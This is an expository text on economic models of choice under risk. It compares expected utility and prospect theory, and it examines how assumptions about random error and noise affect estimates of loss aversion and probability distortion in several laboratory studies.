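Suppose someone chooses ten times between a sure £10 and an even chance of £20 or nothing, and takes the £10 seven times. Let £0 have a utility of 0 and £10 a utility of 1. If £20 has a utility of 2, the two options are equally good, and the probability of the exact sequence is about 1 in 1,000. If £20 has a utility of 1.5 and the Fechner noise σ is 0.5, the person would be expected to take the £10 69% of the time, and the probability of the sequence rises to about 1 in 450, so these parameters fit better. But a utility of 1 for £20 and a σ of 1 would fit exactly as well, because they also imply 69%. Experimenters need many different pairs of lotteries because a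 single pair can't separate the shape of the utility function from the noise.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-likelihood, which is −6.93 for the first set of parameters and −6.11 for the second. For Orme and Hey's lotteries, expected utility needs three numbers per person: the utilities of £20 and £30, and σ. Prospect theory needs at least one more, for the distortion of probabilities. It becomes expected utility when there is no distortion, so its best log-likelihood is always at least as high. The table shows how much one extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood to justify including it under three common rules.

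| Rule | Rise needed with 200 choices |
|---|---|
| Akaike criterion | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio test at the 5% level | 1.92 |
| Schwarz criterion | 2.65 |

Of the three, only the Schwarz criterion becomes stricter as the number of choices grows. Even if everyone followed expected utility, the likelihood ratio test would favor the extra parameter for about 4 people in 80.

Orme and Hey concluded that, for many people, several of the rival theories were not clearly better than expected utility. Those people may still have departed from expected utility, since a modest distortion of probabilities is hard to detect when about a quarter of the answers change from one occasion to the next. Orme and Hey suggested that economists might do better to think about the noise than to invent more alternatives.

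### Errors that stop at the best and worst outcomes

Blavatskyy followed this suggestion in his stochastic expected utility theory. A choice between two lotteries works as follows:

1. Each lottery has an ordinary expected utility for the person.
2. A random error raises or lowers the utility of each lottery separately.
3. The error can't make a lottery seem better than its best outcome or worse than its worst. A sure sum has only one outcome, so people value it without error.
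4. Within these limits, an error upwards is as likely as an equal error downwards.
5. The person picks the lottery that now seems better.

Blavatskyy assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with the impossible values cut off. For a lottery that pays h with probability p and otherwise nothing, and a person with linear utility, the standard deviation before the cut is

σh√(p(1 − p))

With σ = 0.5, a 5% chance of $100 has an expected value of $5, and the standard deviation of the error is about $10.90. Errors of up to $5 cancel out because they are equally likely in both directions. Larger errors can only be upwards, since the person never values the lottery at less than zero. The average valuation is therefore about $10.80. By symmetry, the average valuation of a 95% chance of $100 is about $89.20 instead of $95.

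The table compares these valuations with those from Tversky and Kahneman's median probability weights, assuming linear utility in both cases.

| Chance of $100 | Expected value | Bounded errors (σ = 0.5) | Distorted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $11 | $13 |
| 25% | $25 | $30 | $29 |
| 50% | $50 | $50 | $42 |
| 75% | $75 | $70 | $57 |
| 95% | $95 | $89 | $79 |

Both theories predict that people overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and that the pattern reverses for losses. Someone could therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance without misjudging any probability.

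Blavatskyy tested his theory on ten existing data sets. In the first, Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students had priced 28 lotteries with gains and 28 with losses. With two parameters per person for each theory, his theory fitted better than prospect theory for 15 of the 25 students on gains and for 14 on losses. These results amount to a tie, because 25 coin tosses would give 15 or more heads about one time in five. In data from Richard Gonzalez and George Wu, his theory fitted better for all ten people, even though prospect theory had an extra parameter. Those prices were very noisy, however. In 21% of comparisons where one lottery was plainly better, people priced the worse one higher.

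Blavatskyy fitted σ to the average distortion in people's prices without checking whether their answers varied as much as σ implies, which weakens the price data as a test of errors. The median σ for the 25 students was about 0.9 for gains. With linear utility, someone with that σ would price an even chance of $100 at $50 on average, but with a standard deviation of about $27 from one occasion to the next. If the students' prices varied less than that, σ partly measured distorted probabilities rather than errors.

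Orme and Hey's data are a better test, because the same σ has to explain both the distortion and the changed answers. For most of their 80 people, neither theory was significantly better. Among the rest, prospect theory did better by the Akaike criterion, but Blavatskyy's theory did better by the Schwarz criterion, so the result depended on how heavily an extra parameter was penalized.

Because the theory assumes that people make no errors about sure sums, it makes a distinctive prediction for the Allais paradox. John Conlisk asked people to choose between a certain $1 million and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. About 51% took the certain million. When he replaced an 89% chance of $1 million in both options with an 89% chance of nothing, 14% chose the safer option. Under expected utility without error, the two percentages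 should be equal.

Conlisk also asked a similar pair of questions in which no option was certain, and 47% chose the safer option in each. Blavatskyy's theory predicts 49% for both questions, while prospect theory predicts a drop from 53% to 43%. But prospect theory does better on the original pair, predicting 50% and 17%, compared with 42% and 24% for Blavatskyy's theory.

None of the ten data sets includes mixed gambles. Tversky and Kahneman had asked eight questions about them, but the raw answers were lost. Blavatskyy therefore left out loss aversion, so the success of his theory is not evidence about whether λ is above 1. For 16 of the 25 students, σ was lower for losses than for gains, which fits the idea that losses make people pay more attention, though chance could easily produce this majority.

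Expected utility allows for loss aversion here because Blavatskyy applies utility to changes in wealth instead of total wealth. *Loss Aversion* (Blavatskyy, 2008) defines it without relying on prospect theory. One person is more loss averse than another if she prefers a lottery without losses whenever the other person does, and sometimes when the other is indifferent. Under expected utility, this means that the two have the same utility curve for gains, but hers is lower for at least some losses and never higher. The definition can only rank people who agree about every lottery without losses. So if two people's curves for gains differ, an estimated λ of 2 for one and 1.5 for the other doesn't show who is more loss averse.

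### Whether people see a loss as a loss

In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each. They described the outcomes as losses in 16 of the choices, and as a mix of gains and losses in another 16 (mixed gambles). They gave the students money beforehand to cover any losses. For the MBA students, the stated gains and losses went up to $500, and one of the 100 choices counted for real.

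The main question was whether students based their choices on the stated loss or on what they would have left. Suppose a student receives $500 and then faces an even chance of losing it. Prospect theory treats this as a possible loss of $500. A student who adds the two amounts sees an even chance of $500 or nothing, so there is no loss and λ has no effect. Harrison and Swarthout found that most students behaved as if they added the amounts.

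Rank-dependent utility, in which people distort probabilities but don't treat losses separately, fitted best overall. Either this theory or expected utility best described almost every student's choices, and for most students it was rank-dependent utility. Prospect theory did better when students had earned the money they stood to lose.

These results are evidence against expected utility for many of the students, but errors could explain some of the apparent distortion of probabilities. Harrison and Swarthout used Fechner noise, which has no upper or lower limit for each lottery. The table for the $100 lotteries shows that bounded errors can look much like distorted probabilities. The results are also weaker evidence against loss aversion than against using prospect theory to describe laboratory losses, because students who regard the money as the experimenter's may still dislike losing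 their own.

### Two types of people

In *Detecting Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes with Mixed Gambles*, Santos-Pinto, Bruhin and colleagues (2014) tried to make the losses feel real. A week before the experiment, they told students in Zurich by email that they would receive 65 or 130 Swiss francs and would keep the money with 90% probability. In the laboratory, 109 students accepted or rejected 30 mixed gambles in three sets of ten, each with five favourable bets, one fair and four unfavourable.

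| Type of bet | Average number accepted | Students refusing a favourable bet | Students accepting an unfavourable bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of a small gain, 10% chance of a large loss | 3.7 | 68 | 18 |
| Even chance of a gain or a loss | 5.3 | 31 | 18 |
| 10% chance of a large gain, 90% chance of a small loss | 6.9 | 20 | 59 |

Of the 109 students, 78 accepted all five favourable even-chance bets, although students should have refused many of these bets if everyone were loss averse. The students were cautious mainly about bets with a small chance of a large loss, and they took unfavourable bets with a small chance of a large gain.

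To see whether a single theory could cover everyone, Santos-Pinto and colleagues used a mixture model. It assumes that a share π of people follow expected utility and the rest follow another theory, without saying in advance who belongs to which group. The likelihood of one person's choices is

π × (probability under expected utility) + (1 − π) × (probability under the other theory)

The computer estimates π together with the parameters of both theories, then calculates the probability that each person belongs to each group. For example, if π is one half and someone's choices are 20 times as probable under expected utility as under prospect theory, the probability that they belong to the expected utility group is 20/21, or about 95%. If this probability were near 50% for most people, they could not be reliably assigned to either group.

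The model placed nearly everyone clearly in one of two groups, with 52 or 53 of the 109 students following expected utility. For the others, theories based on gains and losses fitted better than theories based on final amounts. Yet neither group showed loss aversion. In the fitted versions of prospect theory, λ was either indistinguishable from 1 or slightly below it. The second group differed mainly in distorting probabilities, especially for gains, and in having a curved value function.

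In previous mixture studies, only about 20% of people were in the expected utility group. Santos-Pinto and colleagues suggest that their figure may be higher because their task was simpler, as people only had to accept or reject bets with two outcomes.

Their 50% could still be too low, because the mixture model used unbounded errors. With linear utility and σ = 0.5, Blavatskyy's theory, which uses bounded errors, predicts that people accept a fair bet with a 10% chance of winning 45 francs and a 90% chance of losing 5 francs 67% of the time. It predicts that they accept the reverse bet, with a 90% chance of winning 5 francs and a 10% chance of losing 45, only 33% of the time. Santos-Pinto and colleagues treat this pattern as incompatible with expected utility plus random errors. Some students in the second group may therefore have followed expected utility with bounded errors.

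### Safer and riskier bets with the same average

Brooks, Peters and Zank (2011), in *Risk Behaviour for Gain, Loss and Mixed Prospects*, gave 90 students in Manchester 95 choices between two lotteries with the same average payoff, one of them riskier. Outcomes ranged from a loss of £15 to a gain of £15, and everyone received £17 for taking part. If people maximized expected utility with near-linear utility, they would be almost indifferent in every choice, so with random errors about half should pick the safer lottery.

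On average, 61% of students picked the safer lottery in the choices without losses, and 41% did in those without gains. Expected utility of final amounts doesn't easily explain this difference. A student who starts with £17 and can lose up to £15 ends up with between £2 and £17, and there is no obvious reason to enjoy risk in that range and dislike it just above. A reference point at £17 explains the difference, if people become less sensitive to additional gains and losses as these get larger.

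In the 51 choices between mixed gambles, people chose the safer lottery exactly 50% of the time on average. Loss aversion predicts that they will prefer the safer lottery, because the riskier one usually increases a possible loss and a possible gain by the same amount. When Brooks and colleagues fitted prospect theory to all the choices, they estimated the loss aversion parameter λ at 0.93, with a margin of error from about 0.81 to 1.05.

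The paper's abstract makes an exception for choices with a sure option, where it reports loss aversion. The published counts don't support this. In six choices, students could take a certain £0 instead of a mixed gamble, such as a 1 in 5 chance of winning £15 and a 1 in 5 chance of losing £15. Between 30 and 48 of the 90 students took the £0 in each choice, and 46% did overall, so students did not generally prefer to avoid the gamble.

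Students differed widely in how they weighed gains and losses, even though λ for the whole sample was near 1. A statistical test of each student's mixed choices classified 30 as loss averse, 27 as gain-seeking and 33 as neither. If everyone had chosen at random, the test would have put at most about four or five people in each of the first two groups. An earlier experiment by Brooks and Zank found twice as many loss-averse people as gain-seekers, so the balance also depends on the gambles. Many of the lotteries in the later experiment had four or five outcomes, which may have made it harder for people to notice how much they could lose.

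### What response times add

People may refuse a bet because they give the loss extra weight or because they were inclined to say no before they saw the amounts. In *Why do people reject mixed gambles?*, Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia proposed the second explanation as an alternative to loss aversion. In *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, they used response times to separate the two explanations.

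Their method is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts somewhere between 0 and 1. The person rejects the bet if it reaches 0 and accepts if it reaches 1. For a bet to win G or lose L, we can write the average drift as

k(G − λL) − c

where k is how strongly the amounts affect the person and c is a fixed reluctance to gamble. Extra weight on losses makes λ larger than 1, so its effect grows with the size of the loss. An inclination to refuse before seeing the bet moves the starting point closer to 0.

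Response times can distinguish two people who accept a bet equally often for different reasons. Suppose both accept it 40% of the time. The first starts at 0.5, but the evidence drifts towards refusal because she gives the loss extra weight. In this model, her acceptances and refusals take equally long on average. The second has no drift but starts at 0.4, which is closer to refusal. By the standard formulas, his acceptances take about 31% longer on average than his refusals.

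Zhao and colleagues could explain how acceptance rates and response times were related only by assuming this early lean towards refusal. Like any general reluctance to bet, the lean can make people look loss averse when only the possible loss varies, as in the bets offered to the German car customers.

An early lean is less useful for explaining why people judge the same fair bet differently depending on the other bets they see. If people learned to lean towards "yes" in sessions where most bets were favourable, they would accept more fair bets in those sessions, but participants in the experiment by Rakow and colleagues accepted fewer.

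### When the error model decides the winner

Blavatskyy's comparison varied the error model along with the theory. He gave expected utility bounded errors that depended on the lottery, but in the choice data he gave prospect theory ordinary Fechner noise. A fairer test would combine every theory with every error model. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna later did this with seven theories and five error models, and found that the ranking of the theories depended on the error model.

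The common ratio effect, in which people choose the sure payment A over B but D over C once the chances are scaled down, shows how this can happen. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, developed a maximum likelihood method that uses which inconsistent answers people give as well as how many. They assumed that each answer has the same chance e of being a slip, so someone who prefers A and C will choose A and D with probability (1 − e)e, and B and C with probability e(1 − e). The two inconsistent patterns should therefore be equally common, and a large excess of A and D counts against expected utility.

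Random preferences lead to the same prediction, because scaling down both chances multiplies both utilities by the same factor and can't change which is higher. But Fechner noise makes the second choice more erratic, so people who prefer A will choose A and D more often than B and C. An excess of A and D is therefore evidence against expected utility only under the other two error models.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that random preferences are the proper version of expected utility for noisy choices, because each choice then follows the theory exactly. Their stricter test, based on what the majority chooses, doesn't require settling this question, but its result still depends on which lotteries the experimenter picks. Under this test, the common ratio effect appeared far more often than its opposite in the older experiments, but each appeared in 10% of cases in newer experiments by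 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues, which covered a wider range of lotteries.

Prices have the same problem. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount, and a lottery is worth £16 to her, a utility of 4. If errors raise or lower this utility by 1 with equal chances, she names £25 or £9. Her average price is then £17, which is £1 too high even though the errors in utility average zero. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with enough curvature and noise, expected utility can produce almost any pair of average prices in the common ratio problems. This bias wouldn't by itself create a gap between selling and buying prices if people made the same errors in both roles, but it is a good reason to report medians as well as averages.

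Estimates for individuals are also sensitive to the error model. In the example from Sung and Wincelberg, Anne is more risk averse than Bob but takes the safe option less often once the stakes triple. Tripling every amount multiplies the difference in utility between the two options by about 1.25 under Anne's utility curve and 2.16 under Bob's, while the noise stays the same. Bob's choices therefore become much more consistent, and Anne's only slightly more.

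Sung and Wincelberg prove that such reversals occur at some stakes for any two people whose utility curves come from either of the two families economists use most. The reversals remain even if each person has a different amount of Fechner noise, or if the noise varies smoothly from one pair of lotteries to another. If a researcher saw only the choices with tripled stakes, the fitted model would still describe Bob as less risk averse, although he took the safe option more often every time. Sung and Wincelberg recommend other utility curves that don't have this problem. A theory with an extra parameter, such as λ, could also do better in a comparison because the parameter makes up for a poor assumption about noise.

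Mixed gambles allow a simpler check. Under any of these error models, expected utility with a near-linear utility function implies that people accept a favourable even-chance bet at least half the time. Acceptance was well above half in Zurich, where 72% of the students took all five such bets.
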